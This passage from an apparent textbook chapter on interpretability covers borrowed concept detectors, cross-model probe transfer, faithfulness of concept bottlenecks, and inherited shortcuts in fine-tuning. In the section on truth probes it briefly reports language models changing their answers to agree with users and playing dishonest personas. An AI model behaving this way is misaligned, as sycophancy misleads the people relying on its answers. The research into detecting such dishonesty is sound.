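A dataset without concept labels may still have labels for a related task. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) wanted to detect pulmonary edema (excess fluid in the lungs) on chest X-rays. They first trained a network to detect an enlarged heart, using a collection of 108,785 X-rays, and then used the 2,048 activations in its last layer as the concepts for the edema task. Patients with heart problems are more likely to develop heart failure, which can cause edema, so features that help with the first diagnosis should help with the second.

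The source task should also be one where the shortcut doesn't help predict the label. Wang and colleagues made the patient's sex a shortcut by removing X-rays until being male had a correlation of 0.65 with edema in the training data. In the original data, being male had a correlation of only −0.025 with an enlarged heart, which the source network was trained to predict, so learning to detect sex would have helped that network little. Wang and colleagues argue that one only needs to know that the target task's shortcut is unlikely to be a shortcut on the source task. An expert can often judge this, but can't check it without knowing what the shortcut is.

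This source needs a large labelled dataset and someone who understands how the two tasks are related. Its main limitation is that the 2,048 numbers have no names, so nobody can inspect their weights as they would the weight on a named concept like "blue-whitish veil". The source classifier's final output has a name, "enlarged heart", but this single score leaves out most of what the network learned.

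Borrowed features also seldom cover everything useful. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a label Y = C + U, where C is a known concept and U an unknown one. Suppose a shortcut S always equals C in training. Then every prediction of the form

Ŷ = (1 − t)C + U + tS

fits the training data perfectly, whatever t is. The solution with the smallest squared weights has t = 0.5, so half the weight that belongs to C goes to the shortcut. Using C alone avoids S but loses U. Fitting C first and then a residual recovers the correct answer if U and S are unrelated. If they are correlated, the residual can pick up S, and the hybrid post-hoc model has the same weakness.

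To avoid this, Wang and colleagues fit both parts together with the penalty

‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²),

where θ_c holds the weights on the borrowed concepts and θₓ the weights on features from an ordinary network. Since θₓ appears in both terms, the model pays more for using features outside the borrowed set. The penalty is as strong as it can be without significantly lowering accuracy on held-out data with the same shortcut.

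They tested this on CUB, where they made the amount of random noise in a picture a shortcut for the species. The concept detectors came from the same dataset, but from pictures without the shortcut. When the noise was removed, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 55.8%. Accuracy barely changed for a model restricted to the concepts (71.6% to 72.8%) and for the model with the penalty (76.0% to 75.2%). On the X-rays, the model with the penalty did better than the alternatives overall, although every method did worse when the test data reversed the link between sex and edema.

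### Concept vectors from words

A vision-language model can supply a concept vector without example images. The usual choice is CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Its training on captioned images gives an image and a matching description similar embeddings, so the text embedding of "stripes" can serve as the concept vector for stripes if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built their word lists from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. For each class name, they looked up what it has, what it is, what it is part of, what its properties are and what it is made of. A cat has whiskers, and a truck has a bumper. This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff. With these concepts instead of the Broden ones, accuracy rose from 0.777 to 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.520 to 0.600 on CIFAR-100. Mean average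 precision on COCO-Stuff rose from 0.741 to 0.755.

It isn't clear that using words caused the improvement, because the new banks were also larger and were tailored to the classes using ConceptNet. A concept such as "canine" for the class "dog" is also very close to the label. Results on sound were less consistent. Midavaine and colleagues used AudioCLIP, a version of CLIP for audio, with concepts from text. Accuracy fell from 0.613 to 0.558 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of recordings, but from 0.670 to 0.280 on another collection, ESC-50. Adding the residual left accuracy on ESC-50 at 0.280, which is surprising because the residual uses the whole embedding.

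Text vectors can express only what the text encoder represents well. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the blue-whitish veil, so a medical user may still need labelled examples. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate cones of the shared space. The similarity between a picture and a word is therefore safer for ranking pictures than for deciding whether a concept is present.

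#### Translating another network's features

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, extended text vectors to image networks that had never seen captions. They passed pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through both the network and CLIP, and found the matrix W and offset b that minimize the average of

‖W f(x) + b − g(x)‖²,

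where f(x) is the network's embedding and g(x) is CLIP's. This step needs no concept labels. After it, the similarity between W f(x) + b and any text embedding is a concept score, and new concepts require no further training.

The map can only rearrange information that the network already has. Most of the networks, which had trained on ImageNet alone, scored barely above chance at recognizing digits. They did much better on colours, where most of them beat CLIP itself. Moayeri and colleagues also found that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negations and weights the words in a combined description unevenly. They therefore scored each concept separately and combined the results, for example by keeping pictures that scored high for "cat" and low for "indoors".

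They also built a concept bottleneck model for RIVAL10, a dataset with ten classes and labels for 28 attributes. The scores from text predicted the attributes with an average AUROC of 0.8, yet the final classifier was 93.8% accurate, close to the 94.5% of a linear classifier that used the true attributes. Given the errors in the attribute scores, this small difference suggests that the scores also carry information about the class that is unrelated to the attributes they are named after.

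Researchers can use the same scores to compare whole datasets. ObjectNet, a test set of photographs taken in people's homes, scored clearly higher for "indoors" than ImageNet did. A comparison like this could help someone spot a background that changes between training and use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still uses the linear map, together with a language model and a vision-language model that write a separate bank of candidate descriptions for each picture.

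#### Learning a vector from CLIP's scores

Huang and colleagues leave the target network's embeddings unchanged and train a vector v, called a language-guided CAV, in the same space for each concept. They use CLIP to score how similar each of about 1,000 unlabelled *probe images* is to a description of the concept, then train v so that its similarities to the target network's embeddings of those images match CLIP's scores. The scores replace yes-or-no labels and also indicate how strongly each image shows the concept.

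The two networks produce similarities on different scales, so Huang and colleagues first convert each of CLIP's values a to

((a − μ₁) / σ₁) · σ₂ + μ₂,

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of CLIP's values, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of similarities between images in the target network. This made a large difference in their test on Broden, where each concept had only ten positive and ten negative examples. The figures below are averages over nine networks, and guessing would give 50%.

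| Source of the vector | Mean accuracy at detecting the concept |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CAV | 69.2% |
| Text-to-concept map | 70.4% |
| Language-guided CAV without rescaling | 66.7% |
| Language-guided CAV with rescaling | 72.5% |
| Language-guided CAV with all refinements | 74.6% |

The language-guided vectors in this test used the 20 labelled examples as well as CLIP's scores, so the result doesn't show how well text works alone. Huang and colleagues also trained vectors from text alone for 40 ImageNet classes. For each concept, they took the 50 test pictures that CLIP ranked highest and checked how many were among the vector's top 100. Depending on the network, the share was 73% to 86%, compared with about 5% for random vectors. But this measures agreement with CLIP, so a vector that reproduced CLIP's mistakes would score just as well.

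### Moving a detector between language models

A linear map can also transfer a trained detector from one language model to another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran the same text through a small and a large model. They then trained one map in each direction between the models' *residual streams*, the lists of activations that each layer of a language model updates. The loss also penalized any difference between the original activations and the result of applying both maps in turn.

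Suppose that a probe on the small model computes w · h + b from its activations h. Mapping the large model's activations H down gives HP + q, so the probe's score becomes

w · (HP + q) + b = (Pw) · H + (w · q + b).

This is an ordinary linear probe on the large model, with Pw as its concept vector. Chen and colleagues transferred probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million and tested them on eight yes-or-no text classification datasets. Without retraining, they were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

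*Steering vectors*, directions added to a model's activations to change its output, transferred less consistently. Vectors for making a model answer in another language transferred well between two Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. Features that respond to sentence structure transferred more evenly than features tied to meaning, some of which the map lost almost entirely. Many useful concepts concern meaning, so one successful transfer is weak evidence that another will work.

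The method requires access to both models' activations and enough shared text to train the maps, but no new concept labels. A detector from the smaller model can't capture a distinction that only the larger model represents. Chen and colleagues tested only pairs from the same model family with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), and they trained their maps on general internet text. Their results therefore don't establish that a detector would still work when transferred between unrelated models or applied to chat-formatted text.

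## When a borrowed detector still measures its concept

A detector borrowed from another task is *faithful* if its scores match the true presence of the concept in the target task's data. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) defines this by comparison with all detectors of a given form, such as all linear functions of a backbone's activations. A faithful detector has the lowest expected error among them on target inputs, measured against the true concept labels. It can still make many mistakes if, for example, the concept is grass and the activations contain little information about grass.

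A grass detector can fall short of the standard for several reasons:

- Grass looks different in the target data. The source pictures show summer lawns, and the target pictures show dry savannah.
- Grass appeared together with something else in the source data. If every grassy picture had a cow in it, the detector partly detects cows.
- The source labels contain systematic errors. If a vision-language model labelled everything green as grass, the detector also responds to green cars.
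- The fitted direction includes *distractors*, signals such as brightness that have nothing to do with grass but help to separate the example pictures.

### Why task accuracy is weak evidence

As noted earlier, the scores can preserve everything a linear classifier needs even if the concept vectors are meaningless. Suppose that a backbone produces two activations, a₁ and a₂, and someone picks the "concept" vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) at random. The scores are s₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and s₂ = 3a₁ + a₂, and a little algebra recovers the activations:

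a₁ = (2s₂ − s₁) / 5 and a₂ = (3s₁ − s₂) / 5.

A real backbone has hundreds or thousands of activations, but recovering them can take far fewer vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random vectors are almost certain to be enough. If the activations instead lie near a curved surface, which is more plausible, the number of vectors needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. The final classifier may then have to be nonlinear to undo the projection.

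The experiments support this. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose towards that of the original network as Schmalwasser and colleagues added random vectors. Models using real concepts, from Broden, ConceptNet or a language model, were only slightly more accurate than models using the same number of random vectors.

A detector's accuracy also needs a baseline. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fitted linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true positions when the network was pretrained, and still 0.55 when its weights were random.

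### When the concept looks different

*Covariate shift* means that the inputs differ between two datasets while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. A picture of savannah grass would count as grass in either dataset, but the source dataset has few such pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a bound from earlier theory on this problem:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + Ω + λ.

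The divergence d measures how much the disagreement between two detectors of the same form can differ from one dataset to the other. Ω allows for the limited number of examples. λ is the lowest combined error that a single detector of that form can achieve on the two datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible, which requires that the concept means the same thing in both datasets and that one detector can fit both.

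To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures by their activations. If it gets a share ε of them wrong, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

Estimating d needs no concept labels from the target task. If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is zero. If it gets 10% wrong, d is 1.6, and the upper bound on target error is at least 82% even for a detector with a source error of 2%. The bound therefore guarantees very little for datasets that look clearly different. It is more useful for ranking possible sources.

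The main test used Elements, a synthetic dataset from Nicolson and colleagues with pictures of simple objects whose shape, colour and texture are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a backbone on pictures with several objects. The target task was to sort pictures of a single object into 36 classes, such as "red striped square". They then learned the concepts from different sources and passed the concept scores to two classifiers. One learned its weights from the scores, and the other applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. The second classifier could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

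| Source of the concept detectors | Concept accuracy in training setting | Concept accuracy on target | Task accuracy, learned classifier | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different pictures | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
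| Target pictures, 25% of labels flipped at random | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Target pictures, labels from CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Target pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Target pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, even with detectors from visually different pictures, for which the correct rule scored only 21%. Those detectors scored 98% on the source, so high source accuracy didn't reveal the problem either.

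Detectors learned from pictures in which every object had the concept reached a concept accuracy of 70% but a task accuracy of 99% under the correct rule. Their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with those learned from the target data, so they pointed in almost the right direction. The most likely explanation for the low concept accuracy is that the threshold was wrong. A picture full of striped objects probably gets a higher score for stripes than a picture with only one striped object, so a threshold set on the first kind of picture would miss the stripes in the second, even if stripes still scored higher than any other texture.

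Across pairs of these datasets, the estimated divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual change in the detectors' error. For real photographs, Schmalwasser and colleagues matched bird parts in CUB with similar concepts in Broden, such as "bill" with "beak", and found a correlation above 0.85. This second test used only two datasets. They also trained each detector on positive examples from the source and negative ones from the target, so it could partly learn to tell the datasets apart instead of detecting the concept, as could any detector built this way.

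The divergence can also mislead. A date stamp on every target picture would make the datasets easy to tell apart but might not harm a grass detector. And the divergence can be small even when the two datasets define the concept differently.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested a change of appearance more directly by drawing the same scenes in two styles. On a pretrained network, the outputs of position probes had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions within a style and 0.65 when the probes were moved to the other style. For the untrained network, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23, so pretraining helped about as much after the change of style as before it. The moved probes kept part of their ability to rank positions but lost their scale, which made their raw outputs unusable. R² fell as low as −58.8, where always guessing the average position would give zero. After they rescaled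 the outputs using half of the pictures in the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

### Concepts that appear together in the source data

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested whether networks trained to predict concepts confuse concepts that often appear together. When they erased the bill from one bird picture, the network still detected the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still detected two of the three after they removed the whole head.

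They then generated pictures of 3D shapes and varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat facets) appeared together. When the two always appeared together in training, accuracy on test pictures without this correlation was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The network had apparently learned the easier shape and used it to detect both. With all the training data, icosphere accuracy dropped only at correlations of about 0.9 or higher. It dropped at weaker correlations when there was less data, which matters for detectors fit to only a few dozen pictures.

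These networks learned their concepts directly, whereas a borrowed detector usually reads a fixed backbone. But a linear probe's examples have the same ambiguity. Nicolson and colleagues call one concept's vector *entangled* with a second concept if every example of the second concept scores higher on that vector than every example without it. For instance, a grass vector is entangled with cows if every picture with cows scores higher for grass than every picture without them.

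The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If the negatives for grass are all indoor scenes, "outdoors" separates the two sets just as well as "grass". In a melanoma task, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a vector meant, and that entanglement made the resulting explanations uninterpretable. They also cite earlier work, by Ramaswamy and colleagues among others, in which concept explanations depended on which concept examples were used. Position can also matter, since a stripe detector whose examples all had stripes on the left may give lower scores to stripes on the right.

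To look for such mix-ups, Heidemann and colleagues compare a detector's accuracy on test pictures that contain both concepts or neither with its accuracy on those that contain exactly one. On the bird dataset, the more strongly two concepts were correlated, the less accurate the network was on pictures with only one of them. But the check isn't conclusive. On traffic signs, it suggested that the network recognized the number 1 properly, yet erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed the scores for either number, while erasing the 2 changed both.

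### When the labels are systematically wrong

One way to avoid a mismatch between datasets is to have a vision-language model label the target pictures themselves. The model's mistakes then become the problem, and their pattern matters more than their number. Let c(x) be the true label of picture x, c̃(x) the model's label and f(x) the backbone's activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a linear detector trained on the model's labels is also the best one for the true labels if

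E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) · f(x)] = 0,

that is, if the errors, multiplied by each activation, average out to zero. (This holds for standard losses such as least squares and logistic regression.)

Suppose the model answers "boat" for every picture with water. All its errors are then false positives in pictures with high water activations, so the average is well above zero. The detector fits these labels best by partly detecting water.

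Random errors do much less harm. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the average label is 0.75 for pictures with boats and 0.25 for the rest, instead of 1 and 0. The detector's scores move closer together, but they still cross 0.5 at the point where a boat becomes more likely than not. In the Elements experiment, detectors trained with 25% of the labels flipped at random reached 98% concept accuracy on the target. They matched only 75% of their training labels, as a perfect detector would.

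CLIP's labels had a concept accuracy of 56%, and those of DINOv3, another image model, had 58%. Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a description, reached 85%, but the correct rule applied to its labels classified only 4% of the pictures correctly, just above the 2.8% expected from guessing. Each picture shows only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent. A detector can therefore miss many of the concepts that are present and still be right most of the time, which makes accuracy a poor measure for rare concepts.

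Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's mistakes to its training on natural photographs, which look very different from the synthetic test's plain shapes on a white background. The test may therefore exaggerate the problem. But on the bird photographs in CUB, the errors of all three models were also significantly correlated with the backbone's activations.

They suggest ranking imperfect labelling models by the average strength of this correlation. The ranking isn't convincing on its own, because Grounding DINO had the lowest average (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), which would make it the best choice, yet the correct rule did far worse with its detectors. Computing the correlation also requires the true labels for some pictures.

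### Separating a concept and describing it

The direction that separates pictures best can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the usual CAV, the weights of a linear classifier, a *filter*. They propose a *pattern* instead:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t),

where a is the list of activations and t the concept label. With yes-or-no labels, the pattern points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it.

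Suppose that grass adds 1 to the first of two activations, while bright light adds 2 to both.

| Picture | Activations | Filter score (first minus second) | Pattern score (first only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grass, dark | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| No grass, bright | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Grass, dark | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Grass, bright | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |

The filter is (1, −1). It subtracts the light and separates the pictures perfectly with a threshold of 0.5. The pattern is the difference between the averages, (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), which is the change grass makes to the activations. The pattern is a poor detector because a bright picture without grass scores higher than a dark picture with grass.

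The filter's advantage depends on light affecting both activations equally. Suppose that light adds 2 to the first activation and 4 to the second in the target data. A bright picture with grass then has activations (3, 4) and a filter score of −1, so the detector misses the grass even though only the effect of light, a distractor, has changed.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two methods on image datasets where they had inserted or controlled the concept, such as a time stamp on skin-lesion pictures, so they could measure its true effect on the activations. Patterns were closer to the true direction, and filters separated the pictures better, in every convolutional layer of a VGG16 network on all three datasets. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend patterns for changing a concept inside a network and filters for detecting it, as in a post-hoc concept bottleneck model.

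Many directions can also separate the same pictures. In the Elements experiment, the detectors trained with random label errors were 98% accurate on the target but had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the reference vectors. A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two vectors detect different things.

Testing a detector in one layer gives little evidence about a detector for the same concept in another layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors from different layers consistent if, for every input, adding the first to the earlier layer's activations changes the later layer's activations by exactly the second. They found that CAVs from different layers don't meet this condition, so they recommend fitting vectors in several layers.

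### Direct tests on other datasets

#### Skin lesions

The most favourable result comes from medicine, but it doesn't measure detection. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Derm7pt to fit vectors for eight skin-lesion concepts in 48 networks, then computed scores on three other skin-lesion datasets. Each score is based on the share of a class's pictures for which a small step along the vector raises the network's output for that class. The median scores differed between datasets by only 0.022 on average, and the researchers conclude that concept knowledge is largely unaffected by a change of dataset.

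None of the three datasets has concept labels, so nobody could check whether a blue-whitish veil was present where the detector reported one. The scores measure how the network's output responds to a step along the vector, and this may hardly depend on the picture. If only one linear layer followed the chosen layer, the response would be identical for every picture, and the scores could not differ between datasets at all. Even on held-out Derm7pt pictures, the detectors had a modest average F1 score of 0.705. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and random detectors scored about 0.51.)

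#### Social groups in text

Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, did have labels on their target datasets. They fitted CAVs for attributes such as gender, religion and disability to text embeddings. On BIOS, a collection of short biographies, the F1 score for gender was 0.91 when the vectors came from BIOS itself and 0.45 when they came from other datasets. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, the average F1 over several attributes fell from 0.38 to 0.23. F1 depends on the threshold, so a badly placed threshold may explain some of the loss.

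The worst result, 0.08, was on a collection of tweets. The borrowed vectors detected mentions of race, while the labels recorded whether a tweet was in African American or "white" English. These are different concepts with similar names, so the term λ in the bound is not negligible, and even a perfect detector of the original concept would fail.

#### Truth in language models

If a language model represented truth the same way in every task, one probe could check all its answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct on each of seven datasets. The probes transferred well among three datasets of general factual questions, but mostly failed between these and datasets of biology questions or arithmetic problems. Training on all the other tasks together didn't solve the problem,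 nor did the best linear combination of the probes from those tasks.

Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. This is a loose use of the term, because two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional activation space would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much accuracy a probe lost on another task.

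In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But it failed almost completely, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model had changed its answer to agree with the user. It also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, partly because the labels were then reversed, so that a true statement counted as a lie. A probe trained on those reversed labels scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance.

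A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that general and task-specific directions for truth both exist, and that a probe trained on one task may capture a mixture of them. This is compatible with the earlier failures, because the joint probe had labelled examples from every domain, while Azizian and colleagues left out the target task when they tested training on several tasks. A general direction may exist, but finding it required labels from the domains where transfer would otherwise fail.

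Ying and colleagues also propose a better measure of similarity between two probes w_A and w_B:

(w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This ignores differences in directions where the data barely vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the strong result is less surprising than it looks. If one probe is nearly perfect on the target, another whose scores agree with it must do well too. Using the measure also requires a probe already trained on the target, so it can't replace target labels.

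#### A threshold that did not carry over

A detector can keep much of its ability to rank inputs and still be useless at its old threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four language models, using 450 prompts from the XSTest test set. The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?".

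Moving the probes to later models built from the same base models changed their AUROC on XSTest by only −0.011 to +0.027. Moving them to prompts from another source, OR-Bench, lowered their AUROC on the original models from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because these received lower scores.

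Tsatsos also tried the probes' default threshold, where the estimated probability of harm is one half. At that threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test that used only those as its safe examples would have missed this weakness. A classifier given only the text of the prompts had an AUROC of 0.64 on OR-Bench, close to the 0.67 of the weakest probe, which therefore added little to what could be learned from the wording alone.

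### Testing a detector before using it

These results suggest a fairly cheap test, which needs some labelled examples from the target task. For the grass detector, it could run as follows:

1. Write down what counts as grass in the target task, and label a random sample of target pictures by that rule. Add pictures that separate grass from its usual companions, such as cows on sand and empty meadows.
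2. On the random sample, measure how well the scores rank the pictures, for example with AUROC. Then count the misses and false alarms at the old threshold. If the ranking is good but the errors are frequent, set a new threshold on target data. If the ranking is poor, no threshold will help.
3. Compare the error rates with and without cows, and for each class of the target task. Where possible, edit the grass out of some pictures and check that the score falls.
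4. Compare the detector with simple alternatives, such as a probe on an untrained network or, for text, a classifier that sees only the words.

The sample needs more than a handful of pictures, but it doesn't have to be huge. If the detector finds grass in 90 of 100 grassy pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, but if it finds grass in 9 of 10, the margin is about 19 points. Rare combinations, such as cows on sand, need enough pictures of their own.

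Someone who has labelled 100 target pictures could also fit a new detector to them, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues used at most 100 for each concept. It makes sense to fit the new detector on part of the sample and compare the two on the rest. The borrowed detector may still do better if it was trained on many more examples.

Without target labels, a classifier that distinguishes source data from target data can help choose between several sources, but it can't show that the best one is good enough.

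## When a shortcut carries over from one task to another

Reuse can also carry a shortcut from one task to another unintentionally. Most image and text classifiers today start from a *pretrained* network, one already trained on a large general dataset. *Fine-tuning* continues training all of its layers, or only the last one, on the target data. If the pretrained network relies on a shortcut, the fine-tuned one may rely on it too, which is called *bias transfer*.

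### Shared correlations and inherited reliance

Two datasets can contain the same spurious correlation, as the cow and camel pictures and the sheep and antelope pictures do. Two networks trained on them separately from scratch would then both learn to use grass. (This overlap can help protect the target model if the source task's environments reveal that grass is unstable.) In bias transfer, by contrast, the target model's reliance on the shortcut comes from the pretrained weights, and the target data may be free of the correlation.

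*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reports a case of bias that pretraining can't have caused. On QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, older networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias, while pretrained language models fine-tuned on the same data didn't.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) describe the opposite case in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They looked for patterns that a network pretrained on ImageNet associates with one class, such as a yellow circle with "tennis ball" and a mesh of wire with "chain-link fence". They then pasted these patterns onto test pictures from CIFAR-10, which has neither class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 still spread its answers almost evenly over the ten classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet shifted their answers heavily towards particular classes, whether the researchers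 had retrained only the last layer or every layer. The researchers found the same shift on several other target datasets, including ones of birds and food.

A yellow circle is a fair clue to a tennis ball, so it isn't obviously a shortcut on ImageNet. The experiment therefore shows that a feature useful on the source task can become a nuisance on the target task, a slightly broader result than the inheritance of a shortcut.

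Both kinds of transfer can also occur together. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) follows one attention head, a component that selects which parts of a picture to combine, in a network pretrained on ImageNet. On 123 chest X-rays, this head focused on the text annotations in the corners. After fine-tuning of all layers on chest X-rays, it still did so on 121 of them. The annotations correlate with how common the disease is at each institution, so fine-tuning had no reason to suppress the habit. (Attention to a corner doesn't prove that the prediction depends on it.)

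### Why fine-tuning can leave a weight untouched

Salman and colleagues explain inheritance with a linear classifier. It gives an input x the score w · x and converts the score z to a probability with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For an example with label y, which is 0 or 1, the gradient of the usual logistic loss is

(σ(w · x) − y) x.

The part in brackets is a single number, so every update adds some multiple of x to the weights. The total change in the weights therefore always lies in the *span* of the target examples, the set of all their weighted sums. If a direction v is at right angles to every target example, training never changes w · v. Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than input dimensions.

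Suppose two numbers describe each picture. The first is 1 for a stocky animal and −1 for a long-legged one. The second is 1 if there is grass and 0 if there isn't. A classifier trained to tell cows (label 1) from camels (label 0) has the weights (1, 2), so it relies heavily on grass. Someone then fine-tunes it to tell sheep (label 1) from antelope (label 0), using only indoor pictures. Every sheep is (1, 0) and every antelope is (−1, 0).

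The first sheep has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.731. The gradient is (0.731 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.269, 0), so a step of size 1 changes the weights to (1.269, 2). An antelope on grass, (−1, 1), then scores −1.269 + 2 = 0.731, and the classifier classifies it as a sheep with a probability of 67.5%. More indoor pictures would increase the first weight, perhaps enough to correct this error, but the weight on grass would still be 2.

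One picture of an antelope on grass changes that. Its gradient is 0.675 × (−1, 1), and the next step gives the weights (1.944, 1.325). The picture now scores −0.619, which is correct.

The argument is exact only for plain gradient descent on a linear model that keeps its old weights. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights, would slowly wear down the weight on grass as well. With deep networks, people usually discard the last layer and train a new one, so any inherited reliance has to be in the earlier layers. Suppose that these layers reduce each picture to a single activation, a = body + 2 × grass:

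| Picture | Activation |
|---|---|
| Sheep indoors | 1 |
| Sheep on grass | 3 |
| Antelope indoors | −1 |
| Antelope on grass | 1 |

A sheep indoors and an antelope on grass have the same activation, so no new last layer can distinguish them, even if it is trained on perfectly balanced target data. Training all the layers can fix this because it can change how the activation is computed.

### Planted squares, people with dogs, and old men

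Salman and colleagues tested this on real networks, mostly ResNet-18s. In the most controlled experiment, they added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which cover 118 classes, without changing the labels. They pretrained a network on this modified dataset, then adapted it to various target datasets without squares. They measured the share of correctly classified test pictures that the network got wrong once a square was added. A square might cause some errors just by covering part of a picture, so they compared each network with one pretrained on the original ImageNet.

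The other two experiments used natural features. The first used pictures of cats and dogs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, chosen so that people appeared with dogs but never with cats. The target data were 485 new pictures of each animal, none with people. The second used networks pretrained to classify CelebA faces as young or old. The source data had 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. One target dataset had only women, half of them young. Another had 2,500 faces in each of the four groups.

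| Shortcut in the source data | Target data | Last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Carried over | Carried over, but less |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares spread evenly over classes | Partly carried over | Removed |
| People with dogs | No people | Carried over | Carried over |
| Gender as a cue to age | Women only | Carried over | Carried over |
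| Gender as a cue to age | Gender and age balanced | Carried over | Carried over |

The results for the square match the toy example. Balanced target data did not remove the shortcut when layers were frozen, but did when all layers could change. For gender, networks pretrained on the skewed faces remained more sensitive to it than networks pretrained on balanced ones, even after the researchers retrained all layers on balanced data. Gender may have persisted more than the square because cues to gender and age overlap in a face, whereas a square in the corner is easy to separate from the rest of a picture.

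Planting the square on more dog pictures made the source network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the target networks, so a shortcut that is rare in the pretraining data may still carry over. Salman and colleagues also repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with other types of network. After full fine-tuning, which retrains all layers, all of them appeared to resist the square better than ResNet-18, so the main results for full fine-tuning may overstate the danger for other networks.

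### Shortcuts from pretraining without class labels

Many recent networks learn from pictures without class labels, for example by matching pictures to captions. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied whether this kind of pretraining also passes on shortcuts. They traced the similarity between two pictures back to the parts responsible for it. PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, gave two COVID-19 X-rays a high similarity score largely because both had text annotations.

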